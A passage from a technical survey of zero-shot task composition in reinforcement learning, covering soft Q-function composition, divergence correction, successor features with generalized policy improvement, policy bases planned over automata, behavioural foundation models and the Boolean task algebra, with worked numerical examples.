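GenZ-LTL also took fewer steps than StructLTL in its successful episodes on all eight finite-horizon tasks in ZoneEnv-NM, for example 179 against 222 on the first. This is surprising because myopic agents are usually criticized for taking longer routes. Jackermeier and colleagues attribute the result to the reduced observation, which lets the agent learn to move more efficiently, and on these maps that evidently saved more steps than planning the route.

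The size of this effect is uncertain because the two groups measured different results. Both tested the formula from the first row of the DeepLTL results above, except for the names of two colours. In *One Subgoal at a Time*, GenZ-LTL took 250 steps and DeepLTL took 215. In the experiments by Jackermeier and colleagues, GenZ-LTL took 122 and DeepLTL took 187. The disappearing zones can't easily explain why GenZ-LTL's figure halved while DeepLTL's fell much less, so the difference probably comes more from how each group implemented and trained the methods.

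## Combining soft Q-functions of maximum-entropy policies

Composition combines the Q-functions of separate skills by a fixed formula, instead of training one policy to interpret every task. Much of the early theory of such formulas comes from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which rewards the agent for varied behaviour. The formulas from this work combine tasks that the agent pursues at the same time, so they can handle a single subgoal but not a sequence of subgoals.

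### The entropy bonus and the soft Q-function

The maximum-entropy objective adds a bonus for randomness to the ordinary return:

J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ ( r_t + τ H(π(· | s_t)) ) ], summed over all steps t.

H is the entropy of the policy's action probabilities. It is zero when the policy always takes the same action and largest when all actions are equally likely. The temperature τ weights the entropy bonus against the reward, and at τ = 0 the objective is the ordinary one.

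The soft Q-function Q(s, a) is the best achievable sum of future rewards and bonuses after taking action a in s. The optimal policy then has a simple form:

π(a | s) = exp( (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / τ ), where V(s) = τ log Σ exp( Q(s, a) / τ ), summed over all actions a.

The agent chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/τ). If two actions have Q-values of 1 and 0.9, the agent takes the better one 73% of the time at τ = 0.1 and practically always at τ = 0.01.

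This form suggests two ways to combine skills. Adding exponentiated Q-functions resembles "or" because it gives weight to any action that is good for at least one skill. Adding the Q-functions themselves resembles "and" because it multiplies the skills' action probabilities, leaving only actions that are reasonably good for both. The first is exact under strict conditions, while the second is an approximation.

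### Why exponentiated values add

Emanuel Todorov proved the first exact result in 2009, for linearly solvable MDPs. The Bellman equation, which relates the value of a state to the values of the states that can follow it, is normally nonlinear because it contains a maximum over actions. In linearly solvable MDPs, the rewards have a form that makes the equation linear in the exponentiated value function. A weighted sum of solutions is then also a solution, so the agent can solve a combined task by adding weighted solutions to the original tasks. Van Niekerk, James and colleagues (2018) note in *Will it Blend?* that this framework was limited to small tables of states with known transition probabilities, and they extend the result to learned Q-functions.

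Their proof uses a penalty for departing from a reference policy π̄ in place of the entropy bonus. If π̄ chooses uniformly at random, the two differ only by a constant per step. Suppose action a leads from s to s′ with certainty, and there is no discounting. The soft Q-function then satisfies

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + τ log Σ π̄(a′ | s′) exp( Q(s′, a′) / τ ), summed over a′.

Dividing by τ, exponentiating and writing Z for exp(Q/τ) gives

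Z(s, a) = exp( r(s, a) / τ ) · Σ π̄(a′ | s′) Z(s′, a′),

which is linear in Z. If several tasks differ only in the rewards of their terminal states, this equation has the same coefficients for all of them. Now take a new task whose terminal reward r satisfies exp(r/τ) = Σ w_k exp(r_k/τ), where r_k is the terminal reward of task k and the weights w_k are non-negative and sum to 1. The weighted sum of the Z_k has the right values at the terminal states and satisfies the equation everywhere else, so it must be the solution. In terms of Q-functions:

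Q(s, a) = τ log Σ w_k exp( Q_k(s, a) / τ ), summed over the tasks k.

This operation, called a weighted log-sum-exp, has the same form for Q-values as for terminal rewards. *Leveraging Prior Knowledge in Reinforcement Learning via Double-Sided Bounds* (2023) shows why the forms match. At a terminal state the Q-value is the reward, so any exact rule for one must also be the rule for the other.

Each assumption has a role in the derivation:

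- *The transitions are deterministic and the same for all tasks.* With random transitions, the average over next states would be inside the exponential, and the equation would not be linear.
- *All tasks have the same terminal states and differ only in the rewards there.* An episode of the blue skill must therefore also end when the robot enters green. The skills can share a prohibition if yellow is a terminal state with reward −1 in every task.
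- *There is no discounting.* A discount factor would raise the sum in the equation for Z to the power γ.
- *The Q-functions are optimal, and all use the same temperature and reference policy.* Learned networks meet this condition only approximately.

The theorem also requires a finite set of actions. LetterWorld has only four moves, so it could satisfy all of these conditions if every task ended at the same squares. The theorem does not apply to ZoneEnv because its steering is continuous.

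As the temperature falls, the weights lose their influence and the result approaches the largest Q-value. For Q-values of 0.8 and 0.5 with equal weights, the formula gives 0.66 at τ = 1, 0.74 at τ = 0.1 and 0.79 at τ = 0.01. This limit is the obvious candidate for "or". Discounting also causes no problem in this limit, because in a deterministic environment the best plan for "blue or green" is the better of the best plan for blue and the best plan for green.

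At higher temperatures, the combined task only approximates "or". With τ = 1, equal weights and terminal rewards of 1 and 0, a state has a combined reward of 0.62 if it satisfies only one of two skills and 1 if it satisfies both.

Van Niekerk and colleagues tested the formulas in a small video game with six objects, each a square or a circle in one of three colours. The agent saw only the screen image, lost 0.1 per step and gained 1 for collecting a correct object. They trained one deep Q-network to collect purple objects and another to collect blue ones. The agent could then collect objects that were purple or blue, without further training, by using the larger of the two networks' Q-values for each action. In the runs they show, it took the shortest path to a suitable object. At τ = 1, changing the weights shifted how often the agent collected a beige square rather than a purple circle.

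Learning such a task directly was harder. The policy was very random when the temperature was too high, and it no longer kept both options open when the temperature was too low. In a last test, the agent combined the three colour skills and kept playing after each success. It collected all the objects, but greedily, with the same myopic behaviour as methods that pursue one subgoal at a time.

### Averaging Q-functions for "and"

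"And" matters more for robots than "or" according to Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues (2018), in *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, since a robot usually has to reach its target and avoid obstacles at once. They define the combined task by the average of the two rewards, and approximate its Q-function by the average of the two Q-functions, Q_avg = ½(Q₁ + Q₂). This never underestimates the optimal value Q*, because it assumes that the agent can earn the full return of both skills at once. They also prove a limit on the overestimate:

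Q_avg(s, a) ≥ Q*(s, a) ≥ Q_avg(s, a) − C(s, a).

The error term C is the solution of

C(s, a) = γ E[ −τ log Σ √( π₁(a′ | s′) π₂(a′ | s′) ) + max C(s′, a′) ],

where the expectation is over the next state s′, and both the sum and the maximum are over a′. The sum measures how much the two policies overlap. It is 1 if they are identical, which makes the first term zero, and 0 if they have no action in common, which makes that term infinite. (The first term is τ/2 times a standard measure, the Rényi divergence of order ½.) C adds up these disagreements along the worst possible route, as if an adversary were steering the agent to wherever the two policies differ most. A second theorem bounds how much the agent loses by acting on Q_avg, by adding up C along the agent's own route.

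The divergence between two deterministic policies is infinite unless they are identical, so the bound tends to be tighter for policies with high entropy. Haarnoja and colleagues acknowledge that it is probably loose, and a short calculation supports this. With an overlap of 0.9 in every state, γ = 0.99 and τ = 0.1, C is about 1.04. If the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal, the bound guarantees almost nothing, even for two very similar policies.

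In simulation, they trained a robot arm to push a cylinder to a given x-coordinate and, separately, to a given y-coordinate. A maximum-entropy policy for the first task covers many y-coordinates, whereas a deterministic policy settles on a single arbitrary y-coordinate. For three target points, the combined policies left the cylinder an average of 0.09 to 0.15 units from the target, compared with 0.11 to 0.18 units for policies trained directly on the combined task. Combining deterministic policies learned by DDPG, a standard algorithm, also worked reasonably well, although the theory gives no bound for them.

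The best-known result is from a real Sawyer robot arm, which learned to stack Lego blocks in two hours and succeeded in all 20 test trials. Haarnoja and colleagues then placed an obstacle in its way and trained a second policy to avoid it. In ten trials each, the avoidance policy never stacked the blocks, and the stacking policy hit the obstacle every time but still stacked them three times. The combined policy avoided the obstacle and stacked the blocks in all ten. This was a favourable case for averaging because the avoidance policy also earned reward for moving towards the target block, so the two skills required similar movements for much of the way. The method was not strictly zero-shot, since the robot needed a new network to draw actions from the combined Q-function, though training that network required no new data.

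An optimal policy for the averaged reward may not solve the "and" task. Suppose the task is to collect a blue square, and each skill gives a terminal reward of 1 for an object it accepts and 0 otherwise. The average reward is 1 for a blue square but still ½ for a beige one. With a penalty of 0.1 per step, the optimal agent takes the beige square whenever the blue one is more than five steps farther away. Van Niekerk and colleagues averaged their "blue" and "square" skills and saw suboptimal behaviour near beige squares. Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman (2020) obtained exact conjunction and negation in *A Boolean Task Algebra For Reinforcement Learning*. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof (2026), in *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra*, place averaging among the predecessors of that algebra.

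### Two skills that prefer opposite routes

Averaging can also fail at the task it is meant for, maximizing the average reward. Imagine a robot with a blue zone one step to its left and a green zone one step to its right. It can move left, move right or wait, and entering either zone ends the episode. The blue skill earns 1 for entering blue, the green skill earns 1 for entering green, and γ is 0.9. At zero temperature, the values are:

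| Action | Q-value, blue skill | Q-value, green skill | Average of the two | True value for the averaged reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Right | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Wait | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.45 |

Waiting has a Q-value of 0.9 for each skill because the robot can still enter the right zone one step later. But it can enter only one of the two zones, so the true value of waiting is half that. The robot waits because 0.9 is the highest average. It faces the same choice at every step, so it waits forever and gets no reward, although entering either zone would have given it 0.5.

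An entropy bonus reduces the problem but does not remove it. At τ = 0.1, the robot still waits with probability 0.98 at each step. The same two skills work perfectly for "blue or green", because the larger Q-values are 1, 1 and 0.9.

*Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* (Hunt, Barreto and colleagues, 2018) reports this failure in a simulated four-legged robot with two incompatible goals. The robot ended up between the goals when it used averaged Q-functions.

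### Learning the correction

Hunt and colleagues show how to remove the error. For a reward w r₁ + (1 − w) r₂, with w between 0 and 1, they prove that the optimal soft Q-function is exactly

Q_w(s, a) = w Q₁(s, a) + (1 − w) Q₂(s, a) − C_w(s, a),

where the correction C_w solves

C_w(s, a) = −τγ E[ log Σ π₁(a′ | s′)ʷ π₂(a′ | s′)¹⁻ʷ exp( −C_w(s′, a′) / τ ) ].

The expectation is again over s′ and the sum over a′. Haarnoja's error term uses the worst action at every step. Here, actions that lead to large disagreements later get less weight because the agent can avoid them, and the bound becomes an equality. The result holds for random transitions and for rewards anywhere in the environment.

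In the waiting example at τ = 0.1, subtracting the correction of 0.36 from the average Q-value of waiting, 0.94, leaves 0.58. The probability of waiting falls from 0.98 to 0.53. The agent still waits because of the entropy bonus, and the probability of waiting approaches zero as the temperature does.

The agent has to learn C_w as an additional function of the state, the action and the weight w. It can do this before anyone sets the new task, using the experience it collected while learning the two skills. It needs a separate correction for each pair of skills, which makes 66 for the 12 letters of LetterWorld, and combinations of more than two skills are considerably harder to learn. A shortcut is to learn the correction only for w = ½ and multiply it by 4w(1 − w) for other weights. Hunt and colleagues admit that the assumptions behind this are unjustified, but it worked almost as well as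 learning the full correction in all but one of their continuous "tricky" tasks.

In these tasks, each skill earns a reward of 1 at its own target, 0 at the other skill's target, and 0.75 at a target they share. When the skills are weighted equally, the shared target is best because it is worth 0.75, while each of the others is worth 0.5. In the grid version, the two separate targets are in the same corner, so both policies head there and differ only once they arrive. An agent that averaged their Q-functions also went to that corner, as did one using generalized policy improvement, which relies on the values of existing policies for the new task. With the correction, the agent went to the shared target.

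The corrected method also found the shared target with a simulated point mass, a jointed arm, a jumping ball and the four-legged robot. Averaging failed on all four, while generalized policy improvement did well on the last two. Hunt and colleagues also trained a single Q-function that takes w as an input. In theory it is as good as the correction, but it did not learn a good policy for the four-legged robot. Unlike the correction, it also needs the rewards of both tasks at every training step. This requirement matters less for tasks written as formulas, because an agent with a labelling function can compute the reward of every task.

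*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Adamczyk, Arriojas et al., 2022) extends the correction from weighted averages to arbitrary functions of the rewards. It starts with a single solved task whose reward changes. The difference between the new and old Q-functions is the soft Q-function of a third task, whose reward is the change in reward and whose reference policy is the old optimal policy. Standard algorithms can therefore learn the correction, but the agent still has to learn it for each new function.

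### What the Q-functions imply without a correction

If the agent learns nothing further, the skills' Q-functions still limit what the new one can be. Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2023), in *Bounding the Optimal Value Function in Compositional Reinforcement Learning*, derive such limits for random transitions, discounting and rewards in any state, provided that the states and actions are finite:

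| Combined reward | Limit on the optimal Q-function |
|---|---|
| "Or": the larger reward | At least the larger Q-value |
| "And": the smaller reward | At most the smaller Q-value |
| "Not": the negative of the reward | At least the negative of the Q-value |
| Weighted average of rewards | At most the weighted average of Q-values |

These limits hold with or without an entropy bonus, but they can be too weak to identify the right action. Suppose a robot on a slippery floor can go forward and slide into blue or green with equal probability, or turn and reach blue with probability 0.6 and otherwise miss both. Going forward is certain to satisfy "blue or green", but its Q-value is only 0.5 for each skill. An agent that scores each action by the larger of its two Q-values therefore chooses to turn, which scores 0.6. In the waiting example, no action can satisfy "blue and green" at once, so the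 true value of every action is 0. The smaller Q-value for waiting is 0.9, which is a correct upper limit but too far above 0 to be useful.

There is also a bound on the other side, and one on how much the agent loses by acting on the combined Q-values. Both depend on the value function of another task, whose reward measures the one-step error of the combination. The agent could learn this function or replace it with that task's largest reward divided by 1 − γ. With γ = 0.998, the division multiplies the error by 500, so a one-step error of 0.01 gives a bound of 5, even for a task whose value is at most 1.

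Adamczyk and colleagues therefore use the easier limits mainly to speed up further training. In a 6×6 grid, they trained skills for reaching rewards on the left and bottom edges. They then trained a new network on "left or bottom" and corrected its estimates whenever they fell below the larger of the two skills' Q-values. Over 50 runs, agents learned faster with these corrections than without them. Either skill alone solved the combined task. The grid was also deterministic, so the experiment did not test the limits under the random transitions that the theory allows.

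## Successor features and generalized policy improvement

On the slippery floor in the previous section, the agent turned when it should have gone forward, because each skill's Q-value counted only its own colour. If the agent had stored each action's probability of leading to blue and its probability of leading to green, it could have added the two and gone forward. Successor features store this kind of information. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) introduced them together with generalized policy improvement, a rule for choosing among stored policies when the reward changes.

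### Separating behaviour from reward

The method assumes that the reward for each step is a weighted sum of d features:

r(s, a, s′) = φ(s, a, s′) · w

The feature vector φ describes what happened in the step. One feature might be 1 when the robot picks up a blue item and 0 otherwise. The weight vector w gives the worth of each feature. All tasks share an environment and features and differ only in w.

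The successor features of a policy π are the discounted feature counts that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows π:

ψ^π(s, a) = E[ φ₀ + γφ₁ + γ²φ₂ + … ]

Since w is the same at every step, it can move outside the sum, which gives

Q^π(s, a) = ψ^π(s, a) · w.

An agent that has learned ψ can therefore evaluate the policy under any new weights with d multiplications. On the slippery floor, ψ is (0.5, 0.5) for going forward and (0.6, 0) for turning. With weights (1, 1) for "blue or green", going forward has a value of 1 and turning has a value of 0.6, so the agent goes forward.

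The successor features ψ satisfy a Bellman equation in which each feature takes the place of the reward, so the agent can learn them like an ordinary Q-function. The successor representation, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993, is the special case in which ψ is a table and each state has its own feature. Unlike the exact rule for soft Q-functions, the equation for Q^π holds with random transitions, discounting and rewards anywhere in the environment. But it gives the value of an old policy on the new task, and another policy may do much better.

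### The improvement rule and its two theorems

Suppose the agent has stored policies π₁ to πₙ with their successor features. Under generalized policy improvement (GPI), it acts on a new task as follows:

π(s) = arg max over a of [ max over i of ψ^πᵢ(s, a) · w ]

In each state, the agent takes the action with the highest value under any stored policy. It chooses again at every step, so it can follow one policy for a while and then switch to another.

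Barreto and colleagues prove that the new policy is at least as good as every stored policy, in every state and for every first action. Let Q_max(s, a) be the largest of the stored Q-values, and suppose the agent takes action a in state s and arrives in s′. The new policy then picks the action with the highest Q_max, and this Q_max is at least the expected return from following any πᵢ from s′. The reward for the step plus γ times the expected value of the highest Q_max at s′ is therefore at least Q_max(s, a). Repeating this calculation never lowers the estimate, and the estimates converge to the new policy's true value, which must then be at least Q_max. If the stored Q-values contain errors of up to ε, the guarantee weakens by 2ε / (1 − γ).

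The second theorem compares the new policy with the best possible one. If each πⱼ is optimal for its own weights wⱼ, the loss on a task with weights w is limited by

Q*(s, a) − Q^π(s, a) ≤ 2 / (1 − γ) · ( φ_max · min over j of ‖w − wⱼ‖ + ε ),

where φ_max is the length of the longest feature vector. Changing the weights from wⱼ to w changes the reward per step by at most δ = φ_max ‖w − wⱼ‖. This shifts the optimal value by at most δ / (1 − γ), and the value of πⱼ by at most the same amount. So πⱼ itself loses at most twice that on the new task, and GPI does no worse than πⱼ.

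The bound confirms that an agent should do well on a task close to one it has solved, but it is rarely tight enough to be useful. Barreto and colleagues used γ = 0.95 in their first experiment, which makes the bound's leading factor 40. With feature vectors of length 1, the bound then allows a loss of 4 when the distance between the weights is 0.1, in an environment where no episode can earn more than 13. At γ = 0.998, the factor is 1,000.

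### Two items and two stored policies

A robot stands in a corridor with a blue item two steps to its left and a green one three steps to its right. The features count blue and green items collected, and γ is 0.9. One stored policy fetches the blue item and then waits, and the other does the same with the green item. The table gives their successor features at the start and the resulting GPI values for two tasks:

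| First action | ψ, blue policy | ψ, green policy | GPI value, weights (1, 1) | GPI value, weights (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | (0.90, 0) | (0, 0.66) | 0.90 | 1.31 |
| Right | (0.73, 0) | (0, 0.81) | 0.81 | 1.62 |

When both items are worth 1, the robot goes left. Once it has the blue item, the blue policy is worth nothing more and the green policy is still worth 0.66, so the robot turns round and fetches the green item. Its return is 0.90 + 0.53 = 1.43, while neither stored policy alone would have returned more than 0.90. When green is worth twice as much, the robot fetches it first and then returns for blue, which is again the better order.

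Weights express preferences and trade-offs like these well. But a prohibition can only be a negative weight, so the robot will cross yellow if the reward on the other side is large enough. Weights also cannot express "exactly one of the two items", because if each item alone is worth 1, both together are worth 2. Order is also hard to express, since collecting blue and then green produces the same counts as the reverse, apart from discounting.

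Barreto and colleagues point out that the weighted sum can in principle represent any reward function, since a feature can be any function of the step. To express "exactly one", a designer could add a feature that counts the second item collected and give it a weight of −2. But the designer has to add the feature before training, and each new combination or order may need another one.

GPI also can't find behaviour that no stored policy leads to. Suppose the run now ends as soon as the robot collects anything. The blue item is three steps to the left, the green one three steps to the right, and three steps ahead is a box that counts as 0.8 of each. With weights (½, ½), fetching the box is worth 0.65 and fetching a single item 0.41. The robot still fetches a single item, because GPI considers any first action but assumes that a stored policy takes over after it. Both stored policies would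 turn back after a step towards the box, so GPI values that step less than a step towards an item. The robot would choose the box only from the square next to it. The agent that missed the shared target in the grid experiment by Hunt and colleagues had the same problem.

*Neural evidence that humans reuse strategies to solve new tasks* uses this limitation to distinguish two models of how people generalize. On a new task, one model evaluates only the best solutions from training, and the other evaluates all possible solutions.

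### Early experiments

In the first experiment by Barreto and colleagues, an agent moved through four rooms containing 12 objects of three classes. The reward for each class changed every 20,000 steps, which started a new task, for a total of 250 tasks. The agent with successor features earned more than twice the average return of one that reused old policies by a probabilistic rule, which earned about twice as much as ordinary Q-learning. Because the agent with successor features kept learning during each task, the experiment tested faster learning rather than zero-shot performance.

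The second experiment is closer to zero-shot. A simulated two-joint arm was trained to reach four targets, and its performance on eight test targets improved during training, even though it learned no policies for them. However, the features were the distances to all 12 targets, so the agent was also learning to predict its distance to the test targets.

### Which policies to store

The robot with the box lacks only the policy that fetches the box. *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy Transfer* (Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva, 2022) shows how to find all such missing policies. The method uses a convex coverage set, a concept from multi-objective reinforcement learning, where an agent balances several rewards. For every possible weighting of the rewards, the set contains a policy with the highest average return over the start states. If the agent stores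 such a set, GPI is optimal for every weighting, because one of the stored policies is already optimal and GPI does at least as well.

Their algorithm, SFOLS, builds the set one policy at a time. In the box example, let w be the weight of blue and 1 − w the weight of green:

1. SFOLS first learns the best policy for each feature alone. From the start, fetching blue is worth 0.81w and fetching green 0.81(1 − w).
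2. These two lines cross at w = 0.5, where the best stored policy is worth only 0.41. SFOLS learns the best policy for this weighting, which fetches the box and is worth 0.65 at any w.
3. The new line crosses the old ones at w = 0.2 and w = 0.8. Learning at these weightings finds nothing better, so the algorithm stops.

SFOLS only needs to check such crossing points, or corner weights, because an older theorem shows that the stored policies are always furthest from optimal at one of them. It stops after finitely many steps. If the learning algorithm finds policies that are only within ε of optimal, the finished set is also within ε of optimal for every weighting.

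Alegre and colleagues consider only non-negative weights that sum to 1. Fixing the sum doesn't really restrict the tasks, because scaling all the rewards by a positive number doesn't change the best policy. But ruling out negative weights means that a designer who wants to penalize something has to define a negative feature for it. In one of their environments, where a submarine collects treasure, one feature is −1 at every step.

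In that environment, GPI could reproduce every policy in the full set after SFOLS had learned only three. Recombining a few well-chosen policies can thus replace learning the rest. On a simulated arm with four targets, SFOLS took five rounds to reach a level of performance that the competing methods only approached after three times as many. *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard* (2025) further reduces the number of stored policies by training a meta-policy to combine them. It also proves that this method can solve some tasks whose reward is not a weighted sum of the features.

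### Planning over an automaton with a policy basis

A convex coverage set alone can't handle order. In *Planning with a Learned Policy Basis to Optimally Solve Complex Tasks*, Kuric, Infante and colleagues (2024) solve this by giving each automaton state its own weights. They also use features that indicate exits instead of counting items. Exit states are the few states where propositions can become true, and each has one feature, which is 1 when the agent enters it. Every stored policy runs until it reaches an exit, so its successor features give the probability of ending at each exit, discounted by the time it takes.

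For an automaton state u, the weight of exit j is the value of what the agent can still earn after arriving there. Let u′ be the automaton state that follows u when the propositions of exit j become true. If u′ completes the task, the weight is 1. Otherwise the agent repeatedly updates it by

w_j(u) ← γ · max over π and a of ψ^π(e_j, a) · w(u′),

where e_j is the exit itself. (Kuric and colleagues leave the factor γ implicit.) The update needs no new experience, since the agent has already learned every ψ. Each round shrinks the remaining error by at least the factor γ, so the weights converge. The agent then acts by GPI with the weights of its current automaton state.

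On the map from the section on LPOPL, one blue square is 3 steps from the agent and 12 from green, and another is 5 steps from the agent and 2 from green. In the state "blue reached", green has a weight of 1. In "start", the nearer blue square gets a weight of 0.9¹² ≈ 0.28 and the farther one 0.9² = 0.81. The agent's values for heading to the two squares are then 0.23 and 0.53, so it goes to the farther one. LPOPL would learn the same values, but it would have to train on the task, whereas here a short calculation is enough.

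Kuric and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is optimal for any task automaton over the same propositions, even with random transitions, under these conditions:

- The agent has a complete convex coverage set, and its successor features are exact.
- It knows which proposition each exit makes true, and no two propositions are ever true at once.
- Training episodes can start from every exit, because the coverage set guarantees optimal values only from possible start states.
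- There is discounting, and getting from one exit to the next takes at least one step.

An earlier method by Infante, Jonsson and Gómez had a similar guarantee, but only for a restricted class of linearly solvable MDPs.

The new guarantee covers only one known environment, but LetterWorld and ZoneEnv change their layout in every episode, so an agent would need successor features that generalize across maps. For continuous environments, Kuric and colleagues suggest treating a connected region as a single exit. In ZoneEnv that would lose some information, since the remaining distance depends on where the robot enters the zone.

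### Results in two grids and a windy corridor

The experiments used two grids. Delivery has four exits and 225 states, and Office has 121 states and six exits, two each for coffee, mail and offices. In each grid, the agent had to do three tasks it had not trained on, such as getting coffee and mail in any order and then going to an office. Kuric and colleagues compared their method with ordinary Q-learning on the product of environment and automaton, and with the Logical Options Framework, which learns one skill per exit and plans over those skills.

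Their method was the first to reach optimal performance in both grids, although it did very badly in Delivery until it had enough policies to complete a task. On the coffee-and-mail task, the Logical Options Framework settled on a longer route because its guarantee holds only when each proposition has one exit. Q-learning was slowest, and it had to learn each task separately.

Planning was also faster. Each round of planning in the Logical Options Framework covers all environment states, while the new method covers only the exits but compares all stored policies at each one. With 15 stored policies in Delivery and 12 in Office, a round takes about 15 times less computation in Delivery and 10 times less in Office.

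Kuric and colleagues acknowledge that one policy per exit is enough in a deterministic environment, so their larger policy sets matter mainly when transitions are random. They show this in Double Slit, where a random wind blows the agent up or down as it moves right towards a blue and a red exit, either of which completes the task. The best plan is to keep to the middle and commit to an exit as late as possible, but a skill trained for one exit heads for it from the beginning. With a reward of −1 per step, their method scored −19.7 on average and the Logical Options Framework −22.7. The gap is modest relative to the reported spreads of 3.65 and 5.72, respectively.

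This approach can require a very large number of policies. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof give a counterexample in which, with random transitions, each set of acceptable goals may have its own optimal policy. The number of such sets doubles with every added goal, so 6 exits have 63 non-empty sets and 24 exits have almost 17 million. Kuric and colleagues acknowledge that a full set of policies could become impractical with many exits, and suggest splitting the environment or storing an incomplete set. Alegre and colleagues prove a bound on the loss from using an incomplete set.

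### Learned features and pretrained behaviour models

Recent research has moved mostly towards learning the features instead of writing them by hand. Forward-backward representations, which Ahmed Touati and Yann Ollivier introduced in 2021, learn them from experience without any rewards. Let m(s, a, s⁺) be the expected discounted number of visits to state s⁺ after the agent takes action a in s and then follows a given policy. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the method as splitting this quantity into two learned vectors:

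m(s, a, s⁺) ≈ F(s, a, z) · B(s⁺)

The vector z selects one policy from a continuous family, so the agent chooses z instead of searching a list of stored policies. Multiplying the visits to each state s⁺ by the reward r(s⁺) and summing gives the Q-function F(s, a, z) · Σ r(s⁺) B(s⁺). The agent has trained the policy for each z to choose the action with the highest F(s, a, z) · z. For a new reward, it therefore estimates z = Σ r(s⁺) B(s⁺) from sampled states and runs the policy for that z. F has the role of the successor features, and *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) implements the two identically.

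*A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites evidence that this works better than earlier successor-feature methods in a wider range of settings, but adds that it depends on good exploration. Accuracy is also a problem, and according to *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), biased value estimates can reduce the policy to imitating its training data. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) obtains competitive results using features that simply predict the next state and an added term that keeps them from collapsing.

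Researchers call agents of this kind behavioural foundation models. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) defines such a model as an agent that trains on reward-free data from one environment and then immediately produces approximately optimal policies for a broad family of rewards. *BFM-Zero* (2025) applies the idea to a humanoid robot. The model trains in a simulator with unlabelled motion data, and a user can then prompt it with a movement to track or a reward to maximize. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) addresses the still open question of how best to infer z from a reward.

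These models remove the need to anticipate every feature, but they don't solve the problem of order, because z represents a reward for being in certain states. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) allows more general objectives than a sum of rewards, but an objective that depends only on how often the agent visits each state still can't distinguish "blue, then green" from the reverse, except through discounting. In the running example, an automaton would have to supply a new z once the robot has reached blue, much as it supplies new weights in the method by Kuric and colleagues. Their proof of optimality would not carry over, because F and B only approximate the state visits.

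## The Boolean task algebra

Averaging two Q-functions is an unreliable way to express "and", partly because averaging still gives some reward for goals that count for only one of the two skills. In 2020, Nangue Tasse and colleagues presented operations for "and", "or" and "not" that give optimal results under certain conditions. Their agent learns extended Q-functions, which record the value of reaching each goal separately. In June 2026, Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof proved that the agent needs only two of these functions, and that logical operations on sets of goals can replace the operations on Q-functions.

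### Tasks that differ only in their goals

A task in this framework is to reach one of several goals, which ends the episode. The framework assumes nearly the same conditions as the exact soft "or": deterministic transitions, no discounting, and tasks that share their transitions and goals and differ only in the terminal rewards. These rewards are high for a task's desired goals and low for the others. The framework also treats a policy that never reaches a goal as infinitely bad.

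The new part is a definition of "or", "and" and "not" for tasks. "Or" gives each goal the larger of its terminal rewards in the two tasks, and "and" gives it the smaller. "Not" subtracts each goal's reward from the sum of the high and low rewards, which swaps high and low.

"Blue and square" therefore requires a single object that is both blue and square. The LTL formula F blue ∧ F square is a different task because the agent can satisfy it with two separate objects.

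### Why ordinary Q-functions are not enough

Suppose an agent stands in a long corridor with four objects: a blue square 2 steps to its left, a beige circle 3 steps to its left, a beige square 4 steps to its right, and a blue circle 6 steps to its right. The agent can walk over objects, and the episode ends when it picks one up. Each step gives a reward of −0.1, and the terminal reward is 2 for a wanted object and −0.1 for any other.

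The agent has learned ordinary Q-functions for "blue" and "circle", and now has to fetch a blue circle. An obvious way to combine the two is to score each action by the smaller of its Q-values:

| First action | Q-value, "blue" | Q-value, "circle" | Smaller of the two | True value, "blue and circle" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Right | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |

The agent goes left because there is a target object there for each skill, though not the same one. When it reaches the blue square, picking it up scores only −0.1, since the square is worth nothing under the "circle" skill, while walking on to the beige circle scores 1.8. But the circle is worth nothing under the other skill, so the agent turns around when it gets there and keeps walking between the two objects forever.

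No formula could find the right direction from these four Q-values, because they would be the same if the blue circle were 50 steps away or missing. Nangue Tasse and colleagues explain that an ordinary Q-function contains only the value of the nearest desired goal, so it gives the agent no information about a more distant goal that the tasks share.

### A separate value for each goal

An extended Q-function has the goal g as a further argument. It uses an extended reward, which penalizes the agent for ending the episode at any other goal:

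r̄(s, g, a) = r̄_min if s is a goal other than g, and r(s, a) otherwise.

The penalty r̄_min must be so large that the agent never prefers a nearby wrong goal to a distant right one. Nangue Tasse and colleagues set it to at most (r_min − r_max) · D, where r_min and r_max are the smallest and largest possible rewards. D is the diameter of the environment, the number of steps between the two states farthest apart. If the corridor has 12 squares, D is 11 and the penalty is −2.1 × 11 = −23.1 or lower. In practice, they suggest using the lowest number the computer can represent.

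The extended Q-function is then

Q̄(s, g, a) = r̄(s, g, a) + V̄(s′, g),

where V̄(s′, g) is the total extended reward that the agent can expect from the next state s′ while it pursues g. Because of the penalty, an agent that trains on "blue" also learns how to reach the beige objects, and how little they are worth in this task. The largest Q̄-value over all goals is the ordinary Q-value, so the extended function contains everything the ordinary one does.

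To learn Q̄, the agent keeps a list of the goals it has found so far and updates the values for all of them after every step. LPOPL similarly uses each step to update the Q-functions of all its formulas.

The operations on extended Q-functions match those on rewards. Let Q̄_all belong to the task that wants every goal and Q̄_none to the task that wants none:

- *Or:* the larger of Q̄₁(s, g, a) and Q̄₂(s, g, a).
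- *And:* the smaller of the two.
- *Not:* Q̄_all(s, g, a) + Q̄_none(s, g, a) − Q̄(s, g, a).

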